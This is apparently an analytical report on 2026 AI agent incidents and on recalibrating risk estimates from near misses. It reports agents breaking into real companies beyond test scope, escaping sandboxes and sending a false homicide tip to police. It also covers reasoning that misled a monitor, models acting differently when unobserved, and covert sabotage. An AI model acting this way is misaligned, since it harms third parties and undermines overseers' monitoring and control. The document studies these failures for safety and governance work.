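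The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents internet access in its test, so no sandbox failed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs (21%), and that these actions affected real people and organisations. If those 43 runs are among the 122 described earlier, the other models went beyond the scope in one of the remaining 79. The institute published its report on 4 August and no longer enables internet access by default in its hacking tests.

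### Actions on real websites

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed further events from its tests and internal use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four groups: Claude ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data behind a fee or an access code, and got around the limits of its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic describes the impact as minimal and considers these actions much less severe than the break-ins.

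The best-documented case is a false homicide tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to Philadelphia police. Anthropic had asked the model to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. The model wrote that it might have seen someone matching the description, though the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, a list that does not rule out sending a form.

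The police website marked the tip as spam, so no detective received it. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the event. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

Haiku 4.5 is a small, older model. Triggers based on new frontier capability would not have flagged it, because the danger came from an incomplete instruction and a connection to the live web. A trigger based on affordances could have caught the danger, because someone had given the model the ability to act on any page it reached. Anthropic responded by removing that affordance, cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is satisfied that its monitoring works.

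### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's overall ratings for this kind of risk went up in small steps during the year.

| Published | Main models | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 | "Very low but not negligible" |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | "Very low, but higher than for previous models" |
| August | Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2 | "Low" |

The August rating is for misalignment in high-stakes settings. Anthropic cited the recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason for raising it, Axios reported. The system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives the same rating and reason.

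A change from "very low" to "low" could reflect a small or very large increase in estimated risk. Suppose, with invented limits, that "very low" means less than 1 in 10,000 a year and "low" means between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. An estimate would move from "very low" to "low" if it rose by 22%, from 0.9 to 1.1 in 10,000, or 900-fold, from 1 in a million to 9 in 10,000. It could also rise eightfold, from 1.1 to 9 in 10,000, and stay at "low". The NRC's colours for inspection findings are also bands, but the white and yellow bands each have published limits a factor of ten apart, so a reader knows roughly how much a change of colour could mean.

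The April wording was arguably more informative, because "higher than for previous models" at least gives the direction of a shift too small to change the rating.

Anthropic's August rating was "low", but in thezvi's account its numbered claims about occurrence, harm and mitigation lead to "very low". Anthropic chose the higher rating out of caution, thezvi says, because it had become less certain. So the incidents seem to have mattered most in that final choice, which the claims don't determine. thezvi also points out that the claim about deliberately engineered misalignment is rated "low", which would have kept the overall rating from falling below "low".

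These explanations are compatible, but they have different consequences. If Anthropic raised the rating because it had failed to notice the break-ins, better monitoring should lower it again. If engineered misalignment sets the minimum rating, better monitoring of ordinary tests might change nothing, and the rating could have been "low" even if there had been no incidents.

It is also unclear where the break-ins belong in the risk model. None of Anthropic's eight pathways to catastrophe covers a model that hacks a company to finish an exercise. thezvi objects that the whole threat model focuses on intended harm, while much of the damage at OpenAI was a side effect of agents pursuing a test score.

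That criticism of the list is fair, but the break-ins are still relevant to the rating. Anthropic missed attacks that lasted for hours, even though the models did not try to hide them. This is strong evidence about detection, even if it is weak evidence about models with catastrophic aims, so it should affect the claims about mitigation more than the claims about motives.

The report's coverage date was 15 July, and Anthropic didn't find the break-ins until 24 July. Anthropic was right to include them anyway, because they involved the models and testing practices that the report was supposed to describe. In July it considered the break-ins closer to operational failures than to misalignment, since the models seemed to believe that their targets were simulated. It withdrew that explanation on 9 September, and now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on and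 were reckless about possible harm. It also acknowledges that its pre-release tests gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

Anthropic doesn't regard the incidents as showing a new kind of misalignment, but it now thinks the known kinds can have more severe consequences than it had thought before. Under its own formula, this raises the expected harm from known misalignment. But nobody outside the company can tell whether the "low" rating already accounted for the September findings.

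Outside review hasn't settled this. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Reviewers working on those terms can check whether the argument is consistent with the report's evidence, but they can't search the transcripts for events beyond the six already identified.

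### What OpenAI revised

OpenAI called the Hugging Face case a "warning shot" and changed a great deal in response, but its August account gives no risk rating from before or after the incident. Its Preparedness Framework classifies models by capability, and the incident mainly exposed weak containment and bad behaviour, so there was no obvious rating to change.

The revisions were to safeguards and procedures. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI now requires monitoring of their reasoning in all training and testing that involves tools. If a severe alert goes off, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company also built more isolated sandboxes and wrote clearer rules about who can stop a run.

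OpenAI did publish some measurements that would be useful in a risk model. Before the incident, its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test. Those tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the message board. A task from the unsolved group was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one of the others:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

This suggests that the frequency of the initiating event depends heavily on how many impossible tasks a developer sets. Other causes may contribute, since harder tasks also keep agents running longer and OpenAI found that the agents involved used an enormous amount of reasoning. The figure is still more useful to an analyst than a change from one verbal rating to another, but OpenAI hasn't used it to estimate how likely a similar escape is now.

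### Who has to report what

Commitment 9 of the EU's Code of Practice covers serious incidents. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, but it is not due to take effect until 1 January 2027, so it covered none of the events above.

| Rule | What a developer or operator must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code, Commitment 9 | Serious harm linked to its model, or a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
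| SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| RAISE Act | Similar incidents to SB 53 | 72 hours |
| US nuclear rules | Failed safety functions and departures from licence conditions, with or without harm | Hours for urgent events, 60 days for the written report |

The EU Code requires the most detail. After an initial report, developers must send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. They must describe the chain of events and the harm, and analyse the root causes, including any safeguards that failed. They must also report patterns from their monitoring that may be connected to the incident, such as data on near misses, but this duty begins only once there is a serious incident to report. A near miss that materially undermines the case for the model's safety can on its own oblige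 a developer to update its Model Report, as described earlier.

SB 53's definition is narrower. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. It also covers theft or alteration of model weights, and loss of control over a model, if someone is killed or injured as a result. The only incident that doesn't require harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, which counts if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

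Most of the 2026 events fit these definitions badly. Nobody was hurt, and Anthropic found that Claude never tried to conceal what it had done, so Claude's four break-ins probably fall outside SB 53. The Hugging Face case is less clear. The agents got around OpenAI's controls in a test meant to measure hacking, not escape, but whether the case qualifies under SB 53 still depends on whether they used deception and whether the risk of catastrophe materially increased. Under the EU Code, an attack on another company's systems looks like a serious cybersecurity breach. However, the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI never intended to release Internal Model 1. The false police tip would not reach any of the thresholds.

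The deadlines also start when a developer becomes aware of an incident. Anthropic disclosed its three break-ins six days after finding them, so a five-day or 15-day limit would have made little difference. None of these deadlines would have shortened the roughly seven months that the January break-in stayed unknown. Requiring developers to search their records regularly would have done more to reduce that delay.

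### What public databases record

Public databases collect events that reach the news or that someone submits. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs one of them, a monitor that uses AI to summarise news stories and label each event as an "incident" if it has caused harm or a "hazard" if it plausibly could.

The entries for Anthropic show how rough this is. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) covers three organisations and gives the period as April to July. That leaves out the January case, which Anthropic disclosed eight days after the entry's date. OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* treats the August risk report as a separate hazard, on the grounds that no harm had occurred, although its summary mentions the cyber incidents. It also attributes the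 decision not to release Model 2 to safety concerns, but Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it never meant to release.

An analyst who counted entries would therefore count a change of rating as a new event. The monitor is useful for finding cases to look up, but its numbers could rise simply because journalists had become more interested.

### Near misses outside every duty

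The nuclear rules are broader because they cover failed safeguards as well as harm. A plant has to report a backup generator that was unavailable for too long, even if it was never needed. The AI equivalents are a filter that doesn't run, a monitor that doesn't cover some agents and a sandbox with a way out. None of the three AI rules clearly makes any of these reportable by itself.

Anthropic's contractor filter gap is one example, and the faults the company found when it reviewed its recent tests of unreleased models are another. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that models had used various sandbox misconfigurations, though without compromising anything outside the sandbox. The nuclear industry would call these degraded conditions, and counting them would be more informative than counting the few that ended in a break-in. Anthropic disclosed them voluntarily,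 but another company could find and fix the same faults without reporting them.

Voluntary disclosure improved during the year. Anthropic plans to publish what it learns about model behaviour more regularly, and Fortune notes that OpenAI disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour in September. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of the risk from agents inside the four companies. But companies can disclose only what they know, and Anthropic took part in the pilot weeks after the January break-in and months before discovering it.

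The 60-day nuclear reporting deadline would also have been too long. If OpenAI had been required to report the agents' unauthorised internet access within 60 days of 26 May, its report would have been due on 25 July, two weeks after the agents broke into Hugging Face. The shorter nuclear deadlines of a few hours would suit this kind of failure better, as long as the staff who saw it recognised that it had to be reported.

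Near misses at customers are even less visible. SB 53 and the RAISE Act put their reporting duties on developers, so if a bank's own controls stop an agent from making a forbidden payment, neither law requires the bank to tell the developer. A developer that has agreed not to keep the bank's data may have no other way to find out.

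## Whether AI near misses can recalibrate a numerical estimate

After the break-ins of 2026, Anthropic raised a verbal rating by one step. A developer with a numerical risk model could in principle respond more precisely by recalibrating it, which means changing its numbers because of what has happened. The argument for using near misses to do this is short:

1. Serious AI accidents are too rare for anyone to estimate their frequency by counting them.
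2. Near misses are much more common.
3. Many near misses begin with the same steps as a serious accident would.
4. A record of near misses is therefore evidence about the probabilities of those steps.
5. The estimate for the whole accident is the product of the steps, so it should change too.

The argument depends mainly on the steps that near misses share with serious incidents. An agent that escapes its sandbox and deletes a stranger's test file has passed the same barrier as one that escapes and wipes a hospital's records. Small escapes are therefore evidence about large ones if the sandbox is equally strong in both cases, but they aren't evidence about whether the hospital keeps backups.

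### A worked update

In the earlier example, an invented company used its risk model to estimate 0.002 serious events per million agent-hours. Suppose its agents then work for 2 million hours and make 9 forbidden attempts, and containment fails in 3 of them.

To combine the old figures with the new record, an analyst has to decide how much evidence the old figures are worth. Suppose the original rate counts as one million hours with 2 attempts. Statisticians express this as a gamma distribution, the usual choice for an uncertain rate. For containment, the analyst uses Beta(0.5, 9.5), which counts as ten earlier attempts with half a failure. Adding the records together gives the new averages:

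attempts per million agent-hours = (2 + 9) / (1 + 2) ≈ 3.67

chance that containment fails = (0.5 + 3) / (10 + 9) ≈ 0.184

| Input | Before | New evidence | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per million agent-hours | 2 | 9 in 2 million hours | 3.67 | 1.8 times |
| Containment fails | 0.05 | 3 of 9 | 0.184 | 3.7 times |
| Monitoring misses the escape | 0.1 | None | 0.1 | None |
| Response comes too late | 0.2 | None | 0.2 | None |
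| Serious events per million agent-hours | 0.002 | | 0.0135 | 6.8 times |

At 50 million agent-hours a year, the company should now expect a serious event about every 18 months instead of every ten years. Most of the increase comes from just three containment failures. If containment had held all nine times, the estimate would have been 0.0019, slightly lower than before, even though the agents made more than twice as many attempts as expected.

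The result also depends on how firmly the analyst believed the original figures. If the analyst had given them as much weight as data from ten million hours and 100 attempts, the same record would have raised the estimate only to 0.0035. Even if the figures for monitoring and response are exactly right, the 95% range for the new estimate of 0.0135 runs from about 0.003 to 0.03. The company can be fairly confident that 0.002 was too low, but it shouldn't put much trust in 0.0135.

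The record contains almost no evidence about monitoring or staff response. If the company learned of the three escapes from the monitor, the list omits any escape the monitor missed, so it can't show how often the monitor fails. There will be no evidence about staff response until someone discovers a missed escape. The figures for monitoring and response are still guesses, and the whole estimate is proportional to each of them.

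### An event tree that nobody has validated

Precursor analysis needs an event tree on which to place the near miss. *The fair reward problem* (2019) points out that the nuclear industry, unlike most others, has mature and detailed models of individual plants. The model for Leibstadt in Switzerland has 309 event trees and 21,730 basic events, according to Wheatley and colleagues. The invented company's tree has one initiating event and three barriers. If the company's agents could cause serious harm in a way the tree omits, near misses on the existing path would not correct the total, however many there were.

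The nuclear programme started with less detail, though, and a rough event tree can be useful if it has the right branches. Sattison reports that the programme's first models were two sets of standard event trees, one for each main type of US reactor, and that they covered only four initiating events. Wheatley and colleagues would like analysts to use simple, generic models again, with probabilities correct to the nearest factor of ten, so that they can pool experience from many plants.

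It isn't yet clear which branches an event tree for AI agents should have. In the January break-in, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abort the task. Anthropic found that the abort command didn't work because of a misconfiguration, and that the model tried to give up seven more times before the session ended. An event tree with a barrier called "the model stops itself" would attribute this failure to the model, although it began with the stop command. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) separates a model's failure to stop from a failure of the stop command, but the evidence in its audit of 22 incidents is patchy. In 13 of them the agent carried on instead of stopping or asking for help, and the reports on another five don't mention stopping.

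It helps to define branches by events that a log can confirm, such as a connection to an outside address. *Deviant Machines* (2026) notes that Anthropic changed its explanation of why systems had acted in its break-ins, but never its account of which systems had acted. A tree with a branch for "the model believes the target is simulated" would have needed redrawing in September. A developer can also check its tree by counting the near misses that don't fit on it. If a third don't fit, the developer should fix the tree before updating any numbers.

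### Unknown exposure

Nine attempts would be alarming in 2 million hours of agent work but reassuring in 200 million, so a count of near misses is hard to interpret without a measure of exposure. For the agent incidents of 2026, *Deviant Machines* found exposure figures only in the UK AI Security Institute's report. The catalogue in *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) lists 13 incidents that involved no attacker in 2025 and 77 in the first ten months of 2026. That is about a sevenfold increase in the yearly rate, but if agents also did seven times as much work, the risk per hour didn't change.

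Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a raw incident count depends on the amount of use and people's readiness to report, as well as the rate of harm. The count itself can also be uncertain. They searched a public database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. For 2025 they found 12 matching entries, together representing between 10,014 and 110,025 cases.

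Self-driving cars are a useful test because California requires companies to report collisions and has records of the miles driven. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with a public database of incidents drawn from the media, where reports were delayed by 170 days on average. It used statistical models to infer from the public database whether the risk was rare, growing or under control. In the conference version, the results' agreement with the official data scored 0.062, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Experts who read the same data noticed changes that the models missed, but a developer would do better to use its own logs than to rely on either method.

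Poor exposure data affect some inputs more than others. The chance that containment fails depends on the number of attempts, not on agent-hours. If the invented company's agents had really worked 4 million hours instead of 2 million, the rate of attempts would be 2.2 and the total 0.0081, still four times the original. When the plausible range covers more than a factor of 100 and experts can't narrow it, Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate, which is better than making up an exposure figure.

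OpenAI has published one of the few usable figures. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the company monitored tens of millions of its internal coding agents' sessions over five months. The monitor raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the highest level. Many of the alerts came from red-teaming and shouldn't count towards the ordinary rate, because people provoked them. If there were 20 million sessions and the monitor would have caught every severe case, their true rate could still be as high as about 0.15 per million sessions.

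Agent-hours may also be the wrong unit. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) describes tests in which researchers planted malicious instructions for agents to come across. The agents read the planted text in only 53% of 33,814 runs. They showed the behavior the researchers were testing for in 20% of the runs where they read the text and 0.2% of the runs where they didn't. Dividing failures by all runs would give a rate of about 11%, roughly half the rate for agents that met the hazard. For break-ins, the equivalent hazard may be a task that an agent can't complete within the rules, since such tasks dominated the Hugging Face message board. But for nine of the 22 incidents in the *Competing-Hazards* audit, it is unclear from the reports whether the agent could have completed its task within the rules.

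### Events that nobody looked for

A developer can count only the near misses it finds. In its widest search for break-ins, Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that an automated first stage had flagged, and the search found all four known cases again. A search that caught only half of such incidents would find all four about 6% of the time, so the result is mildly encouraging. But Anthropic designed the search after it knew about the four cases, and the search may be worse at finding unfamiliar ones. A fairer test would hide staged incidents among the transcripts and count how many the search finds.

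The analyst shouldn't count hours that nobody searched as hours without attempts. If the invented company's records cover only 60% of its 2 million hours, the analyst should use 1.2 million. The rate of attempts then rises to 5 per million hours and the total to about 0.018.

Staff are also more likely to notice an escape than an attempt that the sandbox blocked. Suppose they recorded all three escapes but only half of the contained attempts, so there were 15 attempts instead of 9. The chance that containment fails drops from 18% to 14%, while the rate of attempts rises to 5.7. The total changes little, from 0.0135 to 0.0159, because the two errors nearly cancel. But a company that relied on the incomplete record might spend money on a stronger sandbox when it needed to find out why its agents were making so many attempts.

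### Repairs and new models

People usually fix the cause of a near miss, and then the record describes a system that no longer exists. Anthropic stopped all its hacking evaluations the day it found signs of the break-ins, and has since added a classifier that blocks an agent's attempt to escape, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier is a new barrier in the event tree, and the old record contains no evidence about how often it fails.

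Keeping a separate record for each step preserves more evidence when a safeguard changes. If the invented company replaces its sandbox, it should set aside the three containment failures but keep the nine attempts, which depend mostly on the model. If it assumes that the new sandbox fails 5% of the time, as it first assumed of the old one, its total risk estimate is 0.0037, still nearly twice the original 0.002.

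Data on the early steps also build up quickly. At 50 million agent-hours a year, the company collects 2 million hours in about 15 days. Over three months, at the updated rates, it would expect 46 attempts and about eight containment failures, enough to estimate both steps again for a new model. It would expect fewer than one missed escape in that time, so it would probably replace the model before learning much about monitoring or response.

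Developers can replay old incidents on a new model, as Anthropic did in its simulated hacking exercise. Severely harmful actions were less than half as common with Claude Mythos 5.1 as with Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic also found that, in other tasks that agents couldn't complete without probing the sandbox, the rate of escape attempts fell from 59% with Mythos 5 to zero with Mythos 5.1. No single reduction in the risk estimate would fit both results. The automated tester also tried to provoke bad behaviour, so replays are better for showing whether a probability has risen or fallen than for supplying a new one.

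The replays can be faulty too. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, a Claude coding agent checked 26 replays of real incidents and labelled eight as faulty. *RiskLens* (2026), which studies how to apply past incidents to new products, suggests first listing the circumstances that made the failure possible and checking whether the new system shares them.

### Barriers that fail together

If monitoring misses half of real escapes instead of a tenth, the updated estimate rises fivefold again, from 0.0135 to about 0.068 serious events per million hours. The company should then expect more than three a year.

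A change of this size is plausible. In that break-in, Mythos 5's written reasoning misled the offline monitor, which flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. Once Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

A shared cause of failure can matter even if it is uncommon. Suppose one in ten containment failures has a cause that also makes the monitor fail, and the monitor misses 10% of the rest. The monitor then misses 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19% of all containment failures, almost double the 10% it would miss without the shared cause. Nuclear analysts model such causes explicitly, and Leibstadt's model has 350 groups for common-cause failures. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) lists statistical tools that can do the same for AI, such as Bayesian networks, which represent how one event changes the probability of another. These tools need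 data on how all the barriers performed in the same event. A single escape that got past both the sandbox and the monitor would be better evidence of a shared weakness than hundreds of separate tests of each.

How much safeguards depend on each other can also change without any engineering decision. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) finds that ordinary variation in daily operations can gradually make safeguards less independent, and that a sound control can fail because monitoring is slow.

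Near misses may also be connected to one another. Anthropic's four incidents took place in seven runs, four of which attacked the same company after the same mistake. The agents in the Hugging Face case left one another instructions. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) models errors that make further errors more likely for a while, an effect the simple update does not account for. If the invented company's nine attempts were three bursts of three, they would provide only about as much information as three independent events, and the analyst should widen the range around the estimate.

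### Models that behave differently when someone is watching

A near-miss record comes from monitored work, and a model may behave differently if it thinks nobody is watching. There is some evidence for this. Anthropic reports that when researchers questioned Mythos 5 about its attack, the model was more willing to admit possible harm if told that no outside observer would see its answers.

In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, the model had concluded that something about the situation was fake in every run where it took a severely harmful action. A record made up of tests could therefore exaggerate how reckless a model is in real work. It could also miss any behaviour that the model shows only when it concludes that it is unobserved.

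A developer could test whether visible monitoring affects a model's behavior by randomly showing signs of monitoring during some ordinary work and not the rest, while recording everything in both groups. With ten million agent-hours in each group, a difference between 20 attempts in one and 40 in the other would be hard to attribute to chance, provided the attempts were independent. The experiment would fail if the model could detect the hidden monitoring.

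### Which threats the method suits

Some harms have no near-miss stage that a developer can see. A person could get dangerous instructions from a model in one conversation and use them successfully, without any smaller accidents first. The National Academy of Engineering's *Defining and Analyzing Precursors* (2004) argues that every serious event has probably had a precursor in some sense, but that people have certainly overlooked or dismissed precursors. For misuse, the early signs may be in a laboratory or a criminal's messages, where the developer can't see them.

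| Threat | What near misses can inform | What they leave unknown | How well the method suits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent accidents | Attempts, containment and, with enough escapes, monitoring | Late response and the worst possible harm | Well |
| Cyber misuse | Filter failures and early stages of attacks | Attackers' use of other models, and attacks that nobody traces to AI | Partly |
| Biological misuse | Gaps in filters and access controls | How many people are trying and whether they would succeed | Poorly |
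| Deliberate sabotage by a model | How well monitors catch staged attempts | Whether the model would try, and when | Very poorly |

Agent accidents suit the method because they happen often and on the developer's own computers. Their causes are also fairly ordinary mistakes that will recur often enough to count. Among the 199 incidents in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, 27 involved an agent with more authority than it should have had, and 25 involved an action on the wrong target, such as the wrong file, recipient or amount.

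Cyber misuse produces many attempts, but no single organisation sees a whole attack, because the developer sees the requests and the victim sees the intrusion. Blocking a request doesn't necessarily avert an attack, since the attacker may simply use another model. Insurers that cover companies against cyberattacks know how many policyholders could have made a claim, which gives them a denominator that AI incident databases lack. But a claim usually follows a successful attack, and the victim may not know whether AI was involved. Matching insurers' claims with developers' logs would be more useful than either source alone.

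Serious attempts at biological weapons are so rare that blocked requests mostly measure how often legitimate researchers trigger the filters. Gaps in the safeguards are still informative, and Anthropic revised a rating because of its contractor gap even though its search found no clearly concerning misuse. An analyst could treat such a gap like a broken generator at a nuclear plant and multiply its duration by the rate of serious attempts. But nobody has a good estimate of that rate, so the calculation would mostly show how much the gap increased the risk in relative terms, not the absolute risk.

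Anthropic (2025) treats sabotage by a model separately from harm that people intend. A model that was waiting for an opportunity to sabotage would avoid near misses. Ten million hours without a near miss are almost as likely with a patient saboteur as with an honest model, so they should barely change the estimate. Including them in the gamma calculation would make the estimated risk fall steadily for as long as the model waited. Laboratory cases can't give a frequency, but they can be used to test monitors. Anthropic describes cases in which agents altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript, and uses them to design measurements and safeguards for similar failures.

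### Published attempts at updating

Several researchers have proposed ways to update AI risk estimates automatically. The most ambitious proposal is *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026). Its system predicts how an AI system will interact with its surroundings, measures how far the actual behaviour differs, and updates its estimates of the risk from data, hardware and models. It then restricts whichever of these sources is using too much of a fixed risk budget.

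CENTRY does not measure harm directly, so someone outside the system has to specify how bad each outcome would be and how much risk is acceptable. Its basic version also leaves out human oversight, external tools and the setting in which people use the system. These factors are central to the agent accidents of 2026, though Banerjee and Raju say they can be added to CENTRY. An analyst who used the basic version might attribute the effects of an open internet connection to the model.

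*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) focuses on the probability that a failure leads to harm, given how automated the system is. An organisation would update this probability as incidents accumulate. The formula assumes that, among harmful events, the kind of failure is unrelated to the level of automation. That is doubtful for agents, because giving an agent more freedom also gives it new ways to fail. The paper's main example is the trading firm Knight Capital, chosen partly because the firm's losses are precisely known, but few AI near misses come with such precise figures.

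Precursor methods are most developed for machines with sensors. *Toward Machine Risk Perception* (2026) studies humanoid robots and finds that about 73% of accidents involved two or more warning signs within 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, such as an unstable movement followed by a loss of balance. In its model, the probability of an accident is about 0.8 when three signs occur together. The 73% figure alone can't predict accidents, because robots may often show two signs and recover. AI developers would face the same problem if they studied only the cases that ended badly.

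None of this amounts to a precursor programme for frontier AI. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis in AI safety as still nascent. It distinguishes reconstructing a single event from finding patterns across many, and says that finding patterns requires a common classification and reporting system. Aviation has long had such a system. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) uses aviation as a model because investigators in that field collect near misses as well as accidents and classify the human causes by a standard scheme.

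### What a developer would have to record

To repeat the worked update with real data, a developer would need at least the following.

| What to record | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Agent-hours and number of tasks, by date and configuration | Exposure, kept separate for each version of the system |
| Which hours someone monitored or searched, and how many staged incidents the search found | Correcting for events that nobody noticed |
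| How often agents met the hazard, including tasks they couldn't complete within the rules | A better denominator than hours alone |
| Every forbidden attempt, including those that containment stopped | The rate of the initiating event |
| What each barrier did in each event: held, failed, switched off or not reached | The probability of each step, and whether barriers fail together |
| Whether the agent tried to stop, and whether the stop command worked | Separating the model's behaviour from faults in the software around it |
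| How and when staff learned of the event | Finding out which barriers the record can't test |
| Links with other events, such as a shared prompt or message board | Avoiding counting one cause as several independent events |
| Whether the event came from ordinary work, a test or red-teaming | Keeping provoked behaviour out of the ordinary rate |
| The date and nature of any repair | Deciding which old data still apply |

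The developer also has to decide in advance what it will count. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) counts records, not victims or news articles, and notes whether the agent acted by itself, someone attacked it, a person acted on its output or a tester provoked it. Of its 487 records, 380 involve an agent that acted, and 336 of those involve generative AI. Any of the three totals could be correct for some purpose, but an analyst who switched between them would report a trend that came only from the change in counting.

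Much of this information already exists in developers' logs. Contained attempts are the most likely to go unrecorded, because nothing went wrong and nobody had to respond. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends reporting channels that are easy to use and protect the people who report, with a set routine for turning reports into new tests and procedures. An agent's logs can record a blocked connection automatically, but staff may be the only ones who notice that an alert went to an inbox nobody monitors.

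An analyst reading such a log can easily confuse "held" with "not reached". In the invented example, nine attempts tested the sandbox, but only the three escapes could test the monitor. Suppose an independent search confirms that there were no other escapes and that the monitor caught all three. If the original 10% miss rate is given the weight of five earlier tests, the new rate is 0.5 / (5 + 3), or about 6%. An analyst who counted all nine attempts as tests the monitor passed would get 0.5 / (5 + 9), or under 4%, and would understate the total risk by more than 40%.

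## Whether risk models can keep pace with releases

Even with good records of near misses, a risk model stays out of date until someone turns them into a new estimate, publishes it and has outsiders check it. Developers go on releasing models in the meantime.

### From coverage date to outside review

The dates of Anthropic's August risk report show how long these steps can take.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the coverage date |
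|---|---|---|
| 15 July | Coverage date | 0 |
| 14 August | Anthropic publishes the report | 30 |
| About 1 September | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 | 48 |
| Late September | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 | About 75 |
| 20 October | Jurkovic and colleagues review the misalignment section | 97 |
| 5 November | METR reviews the section on automated research | 113 |

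At least three new models were therefore out before anyone outside the company had published a review. A new version of Haiku, Anthropic's smallest model, seems to have come out in the same weeks. Even a complete list of releases would leave out models that only staff use. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that such a model can already be helping to build its successor while the public record ends with the previous generation. For risks inside the company, time should be counted from the day most employees get access.

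Anthropic may publish a report up to 30 days after its coverage date and may leave six months between reports, so the information in the latest report can be about seven months old just before the next one comes out. Readers who want a reviewed assessment have to accept an older one. If every report took 113 days to get its last review, the newest fully reviewed report would be up to 296 days old (113 + 183) with six-monthly reports and 204 with quarterly ones.

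Most of the 113 days passed after publication, so faster writing at Anthropic would help only a little. METR's review was part of a larger investigation of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny, that investigation took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. METR (2026) evaluated Mythos 5.1 with ten business days of access to the model. For that evaluation, METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran a few tests of its own. An evaluation like that can keep up with releases, but it depends heavily on the developer's figures.

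The February report had a similar delay. METR (2026) published its review of the section on automated research on 8 May. The section's argument covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, but Anthropic had published its assessment of the much stronger Mythos Preview a month before the review came out. The slow review was still useful because METR wrote a second version to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report.

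### How the automated-research rating aged

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for AI that automates AI research. One way to meet it is "dramatic acceleration", which means that the company observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and that automation is plausibly a substantial cause. At double the rate, two years of progress happen in one, so if effective compute normally grows 9-fold in a year, it would grow 81-fold.

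In its public report in August, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. It gave a central estimate of just under 2, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that calling the figure roughly two would have been more informative than calling it less than two.

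By October, METR's own best guess was a factor of 2, although it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. METR's main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

| How METR analysed the index | Acceleration since October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

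METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. METR also warned that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

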